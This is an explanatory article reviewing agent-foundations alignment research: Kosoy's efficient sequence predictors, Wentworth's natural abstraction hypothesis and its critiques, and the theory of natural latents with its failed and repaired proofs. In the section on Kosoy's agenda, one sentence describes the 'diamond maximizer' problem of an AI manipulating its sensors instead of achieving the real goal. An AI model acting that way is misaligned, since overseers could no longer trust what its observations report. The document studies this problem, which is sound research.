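*Stringological sequence prediction III* limits memory use by restricting the programs further. In a layered zipline program, all the rules at the same depth zip the same number of strings, and that number comes from a fixed list R. The program finds a symbol much as a clock gives the time, using steps of 60 for seconds, 60 for minutes and 24 for hours. The program's width is the largest number of names in any layer. The bounds on mistakes and memory for Kosoy's predictor, P³, grow almost in proportion to the width, but the memory can grow exponentially with the number of entries in R.

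| Measure of complexity, m | Paper | Mistakes, up to a constant | Limit on memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automaticity in base k, first digit first | March | k m log(m + 1) (log n)² | Yes |
| Straight-line complexity | March | m log n | Yes |
| Automaticity in base k, last digit first | July | k m log(km) log n | Yes |
| Arithmetic repetition complexity | July | m log n | No useful one |
| Layered zipline complexity | September | m times a power of log n | Yes, for a fixed list R |

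Layered programs can describe fewer sequences compactly than synchronous programs can. In September, Kosoy left open whether a predictor has to accept this limit to save memory, or whether a better method could save memory without it.

### The distance to alignment

All these bounds are for sequences without randomness. If one symbol in every hundred is flipped at random in a simple repeating sequence of a million symbols, a predictor that always follows the original pattern will make about 10,000 mistakes. But the flips break the sequence into thousands of LZ77 pieces, and Kosoy's guarantee allows up to 21 mistakes for each piece, so its limit is several times higher.

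Ordinary text has the same problem. A reader asked how well LZP predicts text, guessing "not great". Kosoy replied that she hadn't tried it, but that the size of the text under LZ77 compression would give a good idea. ZIP files use a form of LZ77 and typically shrink long English texts to about a third of their size, far less than a Fibonacci word can be compressed. Kosoy expects any decent text predictor to need a theory of random processes, and calls the deterministic setting a toy model.

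So the March paper only partly closes the gap. LZP runs on a real computer and learns a much richer class of patterns than a small bandit problem contains. But it doesn't act, pursue goals or handle noise, and language models predict text far better without any such proof. Kosoy suggests that her complexity measures might help explain why deep learning generalizes so well, and that researchers could test this. They could train networks on sequences that differ in straight-line complexity but are otherwise similar, and see whether the simpler ones are easier to learn. A clear result would make the theory relevant to existing AI systems, even if nobody ever used LZP.

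Kosoy has set out the agenda's next steps, and she expects the last of them to bring a full solution to the technical side of alignment within reach.

| Step | What exists so far |
|---|---|
| Richer languages for describing patterns | The July and September papers |
| Prediction of random processes | Leads that Kosoy calls concrete, but no theorem in the three papers |
| Robust reinforcement learning | Regret bounds for infra-Bayesian agents, from algorithms too slow to use |
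| Agents that reason about their own reasoning | An outline in which the agent experiments with an external computer |
| Formal computational realism, the newer name for physicalism | Definitions and theorems about the bridge transform, but no bounds on loss in the original article |

At that point, Kosoy says, the theory would arguably have solved inner alignment and a realistic version of the "diamond maximizer" problem, which is to design an AI that fills the world with real diamonds rather than just manipulating its sensors to show them. Specifying a human user's goal would still require a working version of superimitation.

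The first and third steps have the strongest results, but no one has yet combined them. The sequence predictors are efficient but take no actions, while the infra-Bayesian learners with proven regret bounds take actions but are not efficient. An efficient algorithm that takes actions in a noisy environment would be much better evidence for the plan than another measure of repetition.

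## The natural abstraction hypothesis and its first theorems

Kosoy's predictors do well on sequences that consist of repeated parts. Wentworth asks a related question about the physical world: which of its regularities would any capable learner come to use? In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the post that opened his project in April 2021, he split the hypothesis into three claims:

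- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information that matters far away.
- Human compatibility: people use these summaries as concepts in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: many other kinds of mind learn and use roughly the same summaries.

"Far away" can also mean much later, as in Wentworth's example of a gas in a box. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, and a full description needs three numbers for each molecule's position and three for its velocity. But only three numbers in total still help predict how the gas will behave tomorrow: its energy, number of molecules and volume.

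The hypothesis is that trees, windows and chairs are like the gas in this respect. John Wentworth pointed out in a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, that six numbers are enough to give the position and orientation of a water bottle, with a few more needed for the lid.

Wentworth regards the hypothesis as mainly empirical. He wanted a program that would take a simulated system and return its summaries, so that he could compare them with people's concepts and with what neural networks learn. Calculating the summaries directly is hopeless because the tables would be too large. If each small patch of wood in a chair has ten possible states, a table of how 100 patches at one end depend on the patches at the other needs at least 10¹⁰⁰ entries. Wentworth worked on theorems to find a more compact form for this information.

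### The Telephone Theorem

In the game of Telephone, players whisper a message down a line. Suppose the message is two random bits, and each player passes on the first bit perfectly but gets the second wrong 1% of the time.

| Number of players passed | Chance that the second bit is right | Information about the original message |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.00 bits |
| 1 | 99% | 1.92 bits |
| 10 | 91% | 1.56 bits |
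| 100 | 57% | 1.01 bits |
| No limit | 50% | 1.00 bit |

The second bit is still fairly reliable after ten players, but in the long run it vanishes. The first bit lasts forever. *The Telephone Theorem* extends this all-or-nothing pattern to any chain of layers M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on, in which each layer depends on the earlier ones only through the layer just before it. The argument has four steps:

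1. The information that a layer gives about M₀ never increases along the chain, because no layer can restore what the previous one lost.
2. Information can't fall below zero, so it must approach some limit.
3. Close to that limit, each new layer loses almost nothing.
4. If a layer loses exactly nothing, it supports the same prediction about M₀ as the layer before it. Write fₙ(Mₙ) for the probabilities that someone would give to the possible values of M₀ after seeing Mₙ. Then fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁), with probability 1.

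Wentworth calls this last equation a deterministic constraint. A quantity calculated from one layer always equals a quantity calculated from the next, and this shared value carries all the information that survives. In the game, it is the first bit.

For the gas, the layers are snapshots of all the molecules at successive times, and the constraints are the energy, the number of molecules and the volume, which are the same in every snapshot. The layers can also be arranged in space. Someone who measures a toaster's temperature from across the kitchen relies on the many layers of air between the toaster and the thermometer. The air near the thermometer is cooler than the toaster, but the observer can correct for any predictable difference. Only unpredictable differences, such as those caused by small draughts, destroy information.

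The constraint doesn't have to be exact at any particular layer, as long as it becomes exact in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match a first piece, throws the first away, cuts two more to match each of those, and so on, with a random error of about 1 mm in each cut. After ten rounds there are 1,024 pieces. A single piece is typically off by about 3.2 mm, but the average is off by only about 1 mm, and further rounds hardly change the average. The average therefore preserves information about the original length that no individual piece preserves.

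A commenter found the mathematics close to tautological. The first half of the theorem is that, to predict M₀ from Mₙ, it is enough to know what Mₙ implies about M₀. The second half is that information loss cannot continue forever. The commenter thought Wentworth really wanted fₙ to be something like a temperature or a volume, and had no idea how to find such quantities in general.

This seems right about the gas. In the theorem, fₙ is a probability distribution over the starting states of 10²² molecules, which nobody could write down. Physicists know that it depends on the energy because they know the laws of motion, and the theorem can't replace that knowledge. Wentworth had the more practical hope that a program could look for equations between neighbouring layers, which is much easier than calculating probabilities across a whole system.

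Someone also has to choose the layers, and the choice affects which information is preserved. In the interview, Filan imagined a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the residents' heart rates. Layers that follow the first beam preserve the show, and layers that follow the second preserve the heart rates. Wentworth agreed, and by then he had another definition that did not use layers.

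### Redundant information

The newer definition builds on the observation that useful summaries are available in many places. One can determine how fast a whole gear is turning from any small patch of it, and the temperature of a gas in equilibrium from any sample, but one cannot determine the exact velocity of a single atom from a distant patch.

To isolate this redundant information, Wentworth imagined choosing one variable at random, erasing its value, drawing a new value that fits all the others, and repeating this many times. Information stored in only one variable is lost when that variable is redrawn, so whatever remains at the end must have been stored in more than one variable.

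He argued that everything the Telephone Theorem picks out, for any choice of layers, is a function of this redundant information. He also proposed a third definition, the smallest variable that, once known, makes all the parts of a system independent of one another. This definition later developed into natural latents.

### When a small summary exists

Even if the energy of a gas is the right summary, the molecules' behaviour given that energy might be too complicated to store. Wentworth hoped to rule this out by generalizing a 1930s theorem by Koopman, Pitman and Darmois.

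The original theorem is about estimation. A statistician who has 1,000 independent measurements from a normal distribution, and wants its mean and variance, can throw away everything except two numbers, the sum of the measurements and the sum of their squares. A million measurements would also reduce to two numbers. *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* gives the condition for a summary whose size stays fixed as the data grow. The distribution must have the form

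P(X | Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) × exp(f(Θ) · Σ g(Xᵢ)) × Π h(Xᵢ),

which statisticians call an exponential family. Here Θ stands for the unknown parameters, and the function g takes the useful features from each data point. The summary is the sum of those features. For tosses of a biased coin, g is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, so the summary is the number of heads. For molecules at a given temperature, the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy, so g is the energy.

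*KPD is a weak obstruction* notes that the theorem covers only distributions whose range of possible values doesn't depend on the parameter. For example, if data are drawn uniformly between 0 and an unknown maximum, the largest value seen so far contains all the information in the data about that maximum, even though these distributions don't form an exponential family.

Wentworth's version drops the requirement that the data points be independent. Each variable may depend directly on a few others, as a molecule does on its neighbours. If a small summary still exists, all but a limited number of the variables must have the exponential form.

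The weak point is the assumption that a small summary exists. Nate Soares, then at MIRI, argued in an exchange with Wentworth that this was close to assuming the conclusion. Even if only a few facts connect distant parts of a system, that wouldn't guarantee a small summary of what one part reveals about those facts. Wentworth agreed that this was "a great big gap" and said that he had kept confusing the two ideas.

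He had also hoped to prove that redundant information leads to the exponential form. His proof turned out to be wrong, and by early 2023 he thought there was an 80% chance that the statement itself was false.

### The 2023 review

Jenner, Lang and Chan published the most thorough assessment of this work, *Natural Abstractions*, in March 2023. They wrote out full statements and proofs of the Telephone Theorem and, apart from some technical conditions, the generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem. Both had existed as sketches for about 18 months. They couldn't do the same for the claims about redundant information, some of which were supported only by intuitive arguments. Wentworth told them that the proof sketch for one of these theorems was incorrect.

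They also broke the hypothesis into nine smaller claims. One of these, missing from Wentworth's three-part version, is that natural abstractions are roughly discrete. A mind could keep track of a gear's speed and its temperature, or only a weighted sum of the two, with infinitely many possible weights. If different minds used different weights, their concepts would overlap without matching, and translating between them would be hard. The hypothesis requires speed and temperature to stand out from the weighted sums, but the mathematics defines only the whole body of redundant information and doesn't divide it into concepts.

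No theorem showed that minds converge on the same abstractions, either. The Telephone Theorem is not about minds, and Wentworth had said on the AXRP podcast that he was leaving the question of which agents converge for later. He knew that good performance wouldn't be enough, because a system could encrypt its inputs, work on what looked like noise and decrypt its answers, performing perfectly without any recognizable concepts inside. He expected training to favour strategies that survive small changes to the system or its data, and those strategies to use natural abstractions, but nobody had proved this.

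The theorems didn't show the first of the three original claims, that the summaries are small. Wentworth had once called this claim "basically proven", but he now replied that he had been overexcited. He had assumed from his experience of physics that exact constraints would be few, and he conceded that this was arguably false in general.

Jenner and colleagues had three further objections to the mathematics.

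The first was that information can be present but unusable. A well-encrypted message contains everything the original did, but nobody without the key can read it. By the standards of information theory, a mind that stored only the encrypted version would have the same concept as one that stored the original, but translation between minds requires more than shared information. Wentworth agreed completely and said he had spent the previous month on the problem.

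They also pointed out that redundancy depends on how someone describes the system. Suppose two particles tend to be on the same side of a line, so each one's position carries information about the other's. A physicist could instead describe the same pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. These two quantities might be independent, in which case the new description has no redundant information.

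Wentworth answered that the universe comes with a preferred way of dividing it up, because things interact directly only with their neighbours. He argued that variables mixing five distant patches of space make no sense, and that how a mind describes each small patch doesn't affect the result. One reviewer was tentatively sceptical, since physicists routinely describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it. Many small, local changes of description can also add up to one that involves the whole system. Wentworth's answer works well for a chair, whose parts have fixed neighbours, but is less convincing for economies or friendships, where it is much harder to say which parts are neighbours.

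Their third objection was that the theorems describe infinite limits, while useful concepts apply at intermediate distances. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but not in another galaxy, where it is lost in the noise, or at the heat death of the universe. If only information that survives forever counts as a natural abstraction, the gear's speed doesn't qualify. Wentworth agreed again, and said this was why he had kept his proofs informal. He knew that he needed finite approximations but not how to handle them, and he saw no point in making the wrong version rigorous.

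### Missing experiments

The review's sharpest complaint was that there had been no major empirical test of the hypothesis, almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test it and more than three years after he began work on abstraction. In April, September and December 2021, he had sounded optimistic about running experiments soon. Jenner and colleagues thought ordinary interpretability research was already making progress on whether networks learn similar things.

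Wentworth replied that he had run some fairly simple checks the previous summer, on networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. He said he ran experiments to learn something, not to provide an impressive defence. He said he already had plenty of informal evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, and that for the details still in doubt, he couldn't tell whether an experiment would measure the right thing.

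He also disputed the comparison with interpretability. The reviewers had argued that researchers understand a network's inputs, so they can work out what its internal parts mean by following how it transforms those inputs. Wentworth answered that a neural network already is a complete list of such transformations, so if inputs and transformations were enough, there would be no interpretability problem. The method had worked for small pieces, such as edge detectors, but broke down in later layers.

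Wentworth responded to the criticism about precision by saying that academic incentives push researchers towards defensible work and away from finding the truth quickly. The reviewers accepted this but still thought more precision would help him find the truth faster. The record supports them, because writing the claims out had exposed the gap between "information survives" and "a small summary survives", and Wentworth had been relying on the second. He had also written in one post that he would ignore certain subtleties and hope that a mathematician would clean them up, but Jenner and colleagues observed that none had.

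One of the three reviewers later wrote that they stood by the criticisms but regretted not making their overall disagreement clearer. That reviewer still found Wentworth's account of the agenda "wildly more optimistic" than their own. Another reader suggested adding learning theory, since a claim about what all minds learn should cover which concepts they can learn and how much data and computation that takes. Neither theorem involves data or computing power, the main subjects of Kosoy's work.

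### Soares's objection

Soares published his own review 12 days later, according to LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* page. He was a sympathetic critic who had independently arrived at much the same hope. He explained it using the gas example. Someone who knew every detail of the gas's starting state, and had enough computing power, could predict the velocity of molecule number 57 after a long time. Anyone who knew substantially less, even a superintelligence, could do no better than a standard distribution based on the average energy. Soares hoped that ideas such as "tree" and "window" might turn out to be weaker versions of the same phenomenon.

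He spent much of a 36-hour journey questioning Wentworth about the mathematics, and was unimpressed. His main objection was that the theorem about redundant information holds only for an infinite number of variables, while the number of windows is finite.

Suppose a room contains 100 thermometers, each with its own small random error, and someone applies Wentworth's process of erasing one reading at a time and drawing a new one to fit the rest. Each new reading differs slightly from the one it replaces, so the average drifts until no trace of the original temperature remains. With a million thermometers the average drifts more slowly, but the original temperature is still lost eventually. Only an infinite number would preserve it forever. Under the definition, therefore, no finite set of noisy thermometers contains redundant information, even though they all measure the same temperature.

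Physicists often use equations that work for finite systems and ignore mathematicians' worries about infinity. Soares complained that Wentworth claimed to be doing the same but was doing the opposite. He thought that someone could probably repair the theorem and that the result might be worth having. But he felt that Wentworth had oversold his results by implying that his statements in English followed from theorems that were at most suggestive.

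Wentworth replied that their discussions had taken place when his estimate of how widely his mathematics applied was at a peak, partly because Soares's questions then lowered it. He had definitely underestimated the difficulty of finite approximations. He doubted that this explained the whole difference between them. Another commenter, who asked Wentworth about his progress every month or two, hadn't felt misled, because Wentworth always said that the mathematics wasn't yet robust.

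Soares also predicted that any definition loose enough to include windows would include a vast number of other abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and goals would determine which of them it used. Whether he is right depends on what trained systems learn, so a better theorem about gases can't settle it.

### Evidence from networks and brains

By 2023 there was a fair amount of evidence on this, and it pointed both ways. Jenner and colleagues collected much of it.

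Separately trained image-recognition networks often develop similar circuits and learn to classify pictures in a similar order. Language models of very different sizes contain components that continue patterns from earlier in the text. Researchers have found an internal representation of trees in an image generator and human chess concepts in the game-playing program AlphaZero. The AlphaZero result is more impressive because the program learned only by playing against itself, so it can't have copied the concepts from people.

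There is also evidence against convergence. In their original study of convergent learning, Li and colleagues found that some features in one network had no counterpart in others. McCoy, Min and Linzen trained the language model BERT repeatedly and found that the copies generalized differently to new tasks. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda taught small networks to combine the elements of a mathematical group. The networks learned different representations in different orders, even when they had the same architecture and saw the data in the same order.

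This last result seems to count against a strong version of the hypothesis, because a purely mathematical task and nearly identical networks should have made it easy for the networks to converge on the same solution. A defender could answer that the hypothesis is about physical systems, where noise destroys most information, and that a mathematical group has no noise. That reply is reasonable, but it also means that success on clean mathematical tasks wouldn't support the hypothesis.

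Animal brains show a similar mixture. Fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to lines at a particular angle, but these neurons form a pinwheel pattern in the visual cortex of only some mammals. The function seems to converge more than the layout, which is roughly what Wentworth's hypothesis would need.

Wentworth's favourite evidence is how children learn words. A baby can learn what "apple" means from one or two examples. A million-bit picture has 2^1,000,000 possible values, and a learner with no expectations would need about that many labelled examples to learn which pictures show an apple. So babies must already have a short list of things that words might refer to. This is strong evidence that human learners share some expectations, but babies also share a brain design, so it doesn't show that a different kind of learner would have the same list.

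*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola, makes the broader claim that neural networks converge on a shared model of reality as they become more capable. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* lists it among outputs related to Wentworth's programme, but the paper belongs to mainstream machine learning and doesn't depend on his theorems. Such convergence would support the third part of his hypothesis, but it wouldn't show that redundant information is the reason.

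One critic of both hypotheses objects to the gas example itself. To get from molecules to temperature, a physicist has to choose which microscopic states to group together and add an assumption about the early universe that the laws of motion don't contain. Different observers might therefore choose different summaries. This is a fair point about the foundations of physics, but it only slightly weakens the argument here. An observer who ignored energy would make worse predictions about the gas, and Wentworth relies on that incentive to keep track of energy.

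Another critic asked what would count as strong evidence against the hypothesis if examples of systems that hadn't converged on the same concepts didn't count. Defenders can always say that the system was too simple or didn't need the concept, and sometimes they are right. People on a tropical island have no concept of snow, but this isn't evidence that snow is an unnatural category, since they would learn the concept quickly if they saw snow. The hypothesis would be easier to test if it specified which systems should share which concepts.

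### From shared concepts to human values

Even if networks converge with one another, they might all converge on concepts that people don't use. Language models are poor evidence that networks and people converge on the same concepts, because they learn from human writing and could pick up human concepts from it whether or not those concepts are natural.

If networks also share everyday human concepts, those concepts cover most of the things people care about. Wentworth told AXRP that he cares about his trousers, windows and trees, and not much about fluctuations in quantum fields. He initially gave about a 70% chance that the hypothesis was true and that the things people care about are natural abstractions, and later raised this to at least 85%. He was less sure that human values are a natural abstraction. A system can have excellent concepts of trees, people and pain without having a single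 concept that corresponds to what people would want done about them.

Values may fit the hypothesis particularly badly. One commenter argued that a human concept will be natural only if it depends mostly on the thing it describes, and not on people's evolutionary history, culture or biology. "Tree" probably passes this test, but humour probably doesn't, because what makes a joke funny depends much more on the listener than on the sounds. An alien who studied the sounds might never see why anyone laughed. Fairness and dignity could also depend mostly on the people judging them.

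The commenter added that an otherwise unnatural concept can become natural if sufficiently influential agents use it. If people act on their sense of humour, it affects what they broadcast, whom they marry and whom they elect, so anyone who wants to predict events on Earth has a reason to learn it. Wentworth agreed, and pointed out that the same can happen without agents. If the Earth were destroyed and only one tree survived, most of its DNA would be useless for predicting anything else, but as long as there are forests, the sequence helps to predict what other trees are like.

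By this argument, an AI system would probably understand humour, but that wouldn't give it any reason to find jokes funny or to care whether people go on laughing. Wentworth's plan only requires the system to understand the concept, because researchers would supply the motive by pointing the system at it. To do that, they would need to find the concept inside the system and distinguish it from similar ones, such as "what people say is funny" or "what makes people press the laugh button".

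## Natural latents: when two minds' concepts can be translated

Retargeting an AI system requires a concept inside the system that corresponds to one of the user's. Two models of the world can make the same predictions with different internal variables, so good predictions don't guarantee that such a concept exists. Wentworth and Lorell's theory of natural latents describes a kind of concept for which the correspondence must exist. In 2023, critics found that some of the central theorems held only in infinite limits, a weakness the theory also addresses. *Natural Latents*, the post that first set out the mathematics, listed a good treatment of approximation among the major pieces that had been missing.

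### Mediation and redundancy

A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between an English and a French dictionary of equal size, and then picks two words from it at random. An observer sees only the words. The language is a latent with two useful properties:

- Mediation: to someone who knows the language, the first word gives no further information about the second.
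- Redundancy: either word alone reveals the language.

A natural latent has both. Write X₁ and X₂ for the observations and Λ for the latent. Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are conditionally independent given Λ. Redundancy means that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

for some functions f₁ and f₂. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, with two distant chunks of the gas as the observations.

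Real cases usually meet the conditions only approximately. Some words, such as "table", appear in both dictionaries and don't reveal the language. Wentworth and Lorell measure such errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log₂(P(x)/Q(x)).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q is the average number of extra bits needed to record outcomes that follow P using a code designed for Q. The order of P and Q matters. If a coin is fair but the code assumes 90% heads, recording each toss takes an average of 0.74 extra bits. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time but the code assumes it is fair, the average is 0.53 extra bits.

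For mediation, P is the actual distribution and Q is the nearest equivalent in which the condition holds exactly. The error is

D(P(Λ, X₁, X₂) ‖ P(Λ) P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)).

This equals I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the number of bits that one observation gives about the other to someone who knows Λ. For redundancy, the same method gives the conditional entropies H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂), the average number of bits about Λ that someone lacks after seeing one observation. If 5% of the words in each dictionary also appear in the other, 5% of the time a word leaves the two languages equally likely, and the observer lacks one bit. Each redundancy error is therefore 0.05 bits.

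### A coin flipped 1,000 times

A coin of unknown bias is a harder case. Suppose someone flips it 1,000 times, and let X₁ be the first 500 flips and X₂ the last 500. If the coin lands heads with probability p, the flips are independent given p, so the bias mediates exactly. The share of heads in each half is an estimate of p, with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/500),

which is never more than √(0.25/500) ≈ 0.022. Each half therefore recovers the bias to within about 0.02. Wentworth and Lorell use rolls of a die instead of a coin, and recommend splitting them into two halves because their bound on the error gets worse as the number of observations rises.

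Recovering the bias to within 0.02 doesn't quite satisfy the redundancy condition. Neither half reveals the fourth decimal place of p, so someone who wanted the exact value would still lack many bits. This is why the theory has two versions of redundancy:

- A deterministic natural latent is one that each observation nearly determines by itself. The errors are H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂).
- A stochastic natural latent only has to be one about which the second observation adds little to the first. The errors are I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂).

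If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the first half of the flips gives about 3.9 bits of information about the bias, and the second half adds about 0.5. More flips wouldn't remove that half bit, because doubling the data always narrows the estimate by the same factor. As a stochastic latent, the exact bias has a mediation error of zero and two redundancy errors of 0.5 bits each, for a total of 1 bit.

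In an example from *$500 Bounty Problem*, the deterministic latent is the first binary digit of a coin's bias, which roughly indicates whether heads is more likely than tails. With 500 flips in each half of the data, seeing either half leaves an average of only about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about this digit. But the digit is a poor mediator, because someone who knows only that the coin favours heads can still learn about 2.5 bits about the second half from the first. Dividing the biases into narrower ranges would reduce this mediation error but make it harder to tell from one half alone which range contains the coin's bias.

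### The translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell's September 2025 paper, *Natural Latents*, considers two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who meet three conditions:

- They agree on a way to divide some part of the world into X₁ and X₂.
- They give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- Each of them has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂.

Alice wants to be sure, without knowing how Bob's mind works, that her latent is a function of his, whichever mediating latent he uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can be sure of this if and only if her latent is natural in the deterministic sense.

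In the dictionary example, Alice's latent is the language. Bob might instead imagine five books, three identical English ones and two identical French ones. As long as the English books have a total probability of 1/2, he makes the same predictions as Alice. Anyone who knows which book he has in mind can work out the language, but the language doesn't identify the book. Translation works in both directions only if Bob's latent is natural too. Wentworth and Lorell had already shown in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* that any two such latents for the same observations carry approximately the same information.

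The "if" part has a short proof. Given any value of Bob's latent B, the observations X₁ and X₂ are independent. Each observation alone determines Alice's latent A, so A must be independent of itself given B. This is possible only if A is constant for each value of B, so A is a function of B.

When the conditions hold only approximately, the same reasoning gives

H(A | B) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | B) + H(A | X₁) + H(A | X₂).

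The uncertainty left in the translation is at most Bob's mediation error plus Alice's two redundancy errors. For dictionaries that share 5% of their words, this limit is 0.1 bits. One example in the paper uses two batches of 1,000 coin flips. A is the median of the first batch, so it shows whether heads or tails was in the majority. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty about A is 0.058 bits, nearly all of it from coins that are very close to fair. The coin's bias therefore determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

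For the "only if" part, suppose that Bob uses X₁ as his latent. This is a valid mediator, because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ from seeing X₁ again. Alice's latent can then be a function of Bob's only if X₁ alone determines it. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ alone must determine it too. These are the redundancy conditions, so Alice's latent must satisfy them to be a function of Bob's whichever mediator he uses.

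This argument relies on allowing Bob very odd concepts. Few minds would memorize half of what they saw and treat that as an explanation, so a weaker condition might be enough for the minds people want to communicate with. The theorem's assumptions are also demanding, because Alice and Bob must make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂, although the paper allows for errors in mediation and redundancy. The paper shows only that a translation exists. Finding or calculating it might be too slow to be practical, so the 2023 reviewers' objection about encrypted information still applies.

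A natural latent is both the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable, so Wentworth and Lorell expect different minds to converge on it. A system with little room to pass information along would favour the smallest summary that still lets it predict one part of the world from another. A system that has to cope with missing inputs would favour information that it can find in many places. These expectations about learning are reasonable, but they are not theorems. Many pairs of observations also have no interesting natural latent.

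### A proof and its counterexample

An earlier version of the paper used stochastic latents, and Wentworth and Lorell thought it mediocre because every result needed an awkward qualification. In the forum version of *Natural Latents*, they said they could now use deterministic latents throughout because they had recently proved that this lost no generality, but that claim turned out to be premature.

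They had conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists with small errors, a deterministic one exists with comparably small errors. This is easy to show when the errors are zero. A table of the possible combinations of X₁ and X₂ then splits into separate blocks, such as pairs of English words and pairs of French words, and a stochastic latent can only be the block's label with random noise added. Removing the noise leaves the label, which is a deterministic latent. The approximate case matters because stochastic latents are easier to look for in data. A researcher can search for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two, but would then want to find the deterministic latent behind them.

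In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered a bounty for a proof. After spending most of the next four months on the problem, they announced a proof of their own in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), where ∃ means "there exists". A reader explained the idea with a mirror that fogs up and skin that gets goose pimples, both depending on the temperature. Provided that they respond to roughly the same range of temperatures, the temperature is approximately a stochastic latent between them. The proof would turn it into a deterministic latent as follows:

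1. Resample the latent. Look at the mirror and draw a new temperature at random, according to how likely each temperature is given the state of the mirror. Someone who has seen the mirror can't learn anything more about this new temperature from the skin, so one of the redundancy conditions holds exactly.
2. Adjust the latent until no change would reduce one of its errors without increasing another.
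3. Merge all the temperatures that imply the same probabilities for the mirror. In this example, the result would probably be a latent with two values, "cases where the mirror fogs" and "cases where it doesn't".

Step 1 relied on an earlier theorem that resampling increases the other errors by at most a fixed factor. Wentworth and Lorell expected the new result to be the basis of nearly all their later work on natural latents. One reader, who had worried that the programme was only reinforcing its foundations, took the proof as a sign that deeper progress was possible.

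In mid-October Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that the resampling theorem was false. They had been working through it as part of a project with Dovetail, which runs a fellowship in agent foundations. The proof scaled probabilities down until the differences between them were tiny, then used an approximation that is accurate for distributions that are close together. But the probabilities shrank along with the differences, so their ratios stayed the same, and KL divergence depends on those ratios. For example, dividing 0.02 and 0.01 by a million makes the difference between them negligible, but one is still twice the other.

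Gillen and Harwood also had a numerical counterexample, in which resampling made one error more than ten times as large as the bigger of the two original redundancy errors. Further examples soon showed that the factor has no upper limit. Some involved very small probabilities, down to 10⁻⁹¹ in one case, which ordinary computer arithmetic can easily get wrong. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar counterexamples but had attributed them to numerical error. One of the two critics had also assumed this and spent a full day looking for a bug before reconsidering.

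Wentworth and Lorell posted their reactions as they checked the argument, and were soon more than 80% confident that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. The damage was smaller than they thought, since the translation theorem doesn't use resampling and so still held. The counterexamples also didn't refute the conjecture about deterministic latents, though it no longer had a proof.

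### A repair with a different measure

In a post on 31 October, Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, proved a version of the resampling theorem with a different measure of error. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M).

A commenter suggested why this helps. D(P‖Q) averages over outcomes that follow P, so it is barely affected when Q gives a high probability to an outcome that is extremely rare under P. After resampling, the outcomes follow Q, and the rare outcome can become common. The Jensen–Shannon divergence counts such a mismatch in both directions. Its square root also behaves like a distance, because going from P to Q through a third distribution is never shorter than going directly. Lorell's proof adds up such distances.

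Write ε₁ and ε₂ for the original redundancy errors and ε_m for the mediation error. Resampling from X₁ reduces the first redundancy error to zero, and the other two become at most

(2√ε₁ + √ε₂)² and (2√ε₁ + √ε_m)².

If all three errors start at 0.01, for example, neither of the remaining ones can exceed 0.09.

This repair restored the resampling step but not the conclusion about deterministic latents, and Lorell wasn't sure that Jensen–Shannon was the right measure for the rest of the theory. KL divergence has a clear meaning for a mind that predicts, since it measures how much worse the mind's predictions are when it uses the wrong model, and a measure chosen because it makes a proof work is harder to justify.

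Gillen and Harwood meanwhile tried to rescue the original conjecture with KL divergence. Harwood pointed out in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that two simple deterministic latents are always available: a copy of one observation and a constant. If X₁ and X₂ are random bits that agree 95% of the time, copying one gives a total error of 0.29 bits. If they agree only 60% of the time, the constant is better, with an error of 0.03 bits.

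Gillen then searched numerically for the best latents of both kinds in a family of distributions. The best deterministic latent was close to a copy when the observations were strongly correlated and close to a constant when they weren't. Its total error never appeared to be more than about twice that of the best stochastic latent. This was good evidence for the conjecture, though it came from only a few families of distributions.

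### The machine-checked proof

Lorell returned to the conjecture in 2026 and spent about a month trying different ways to use leading language models in writing a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The result appeared on 11 August. It covers any two observations with finitely many possible values. For every such pair, there is a deterministic latent Γ such that, for any latent Λ,

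I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ C × [I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂)].

The total deterministic error is therefore at most C times the total stochastic error, with the same C for all distributions. The new proof gave C = 1,771, compared with the C = 9 that the failed proof had seemed to give.

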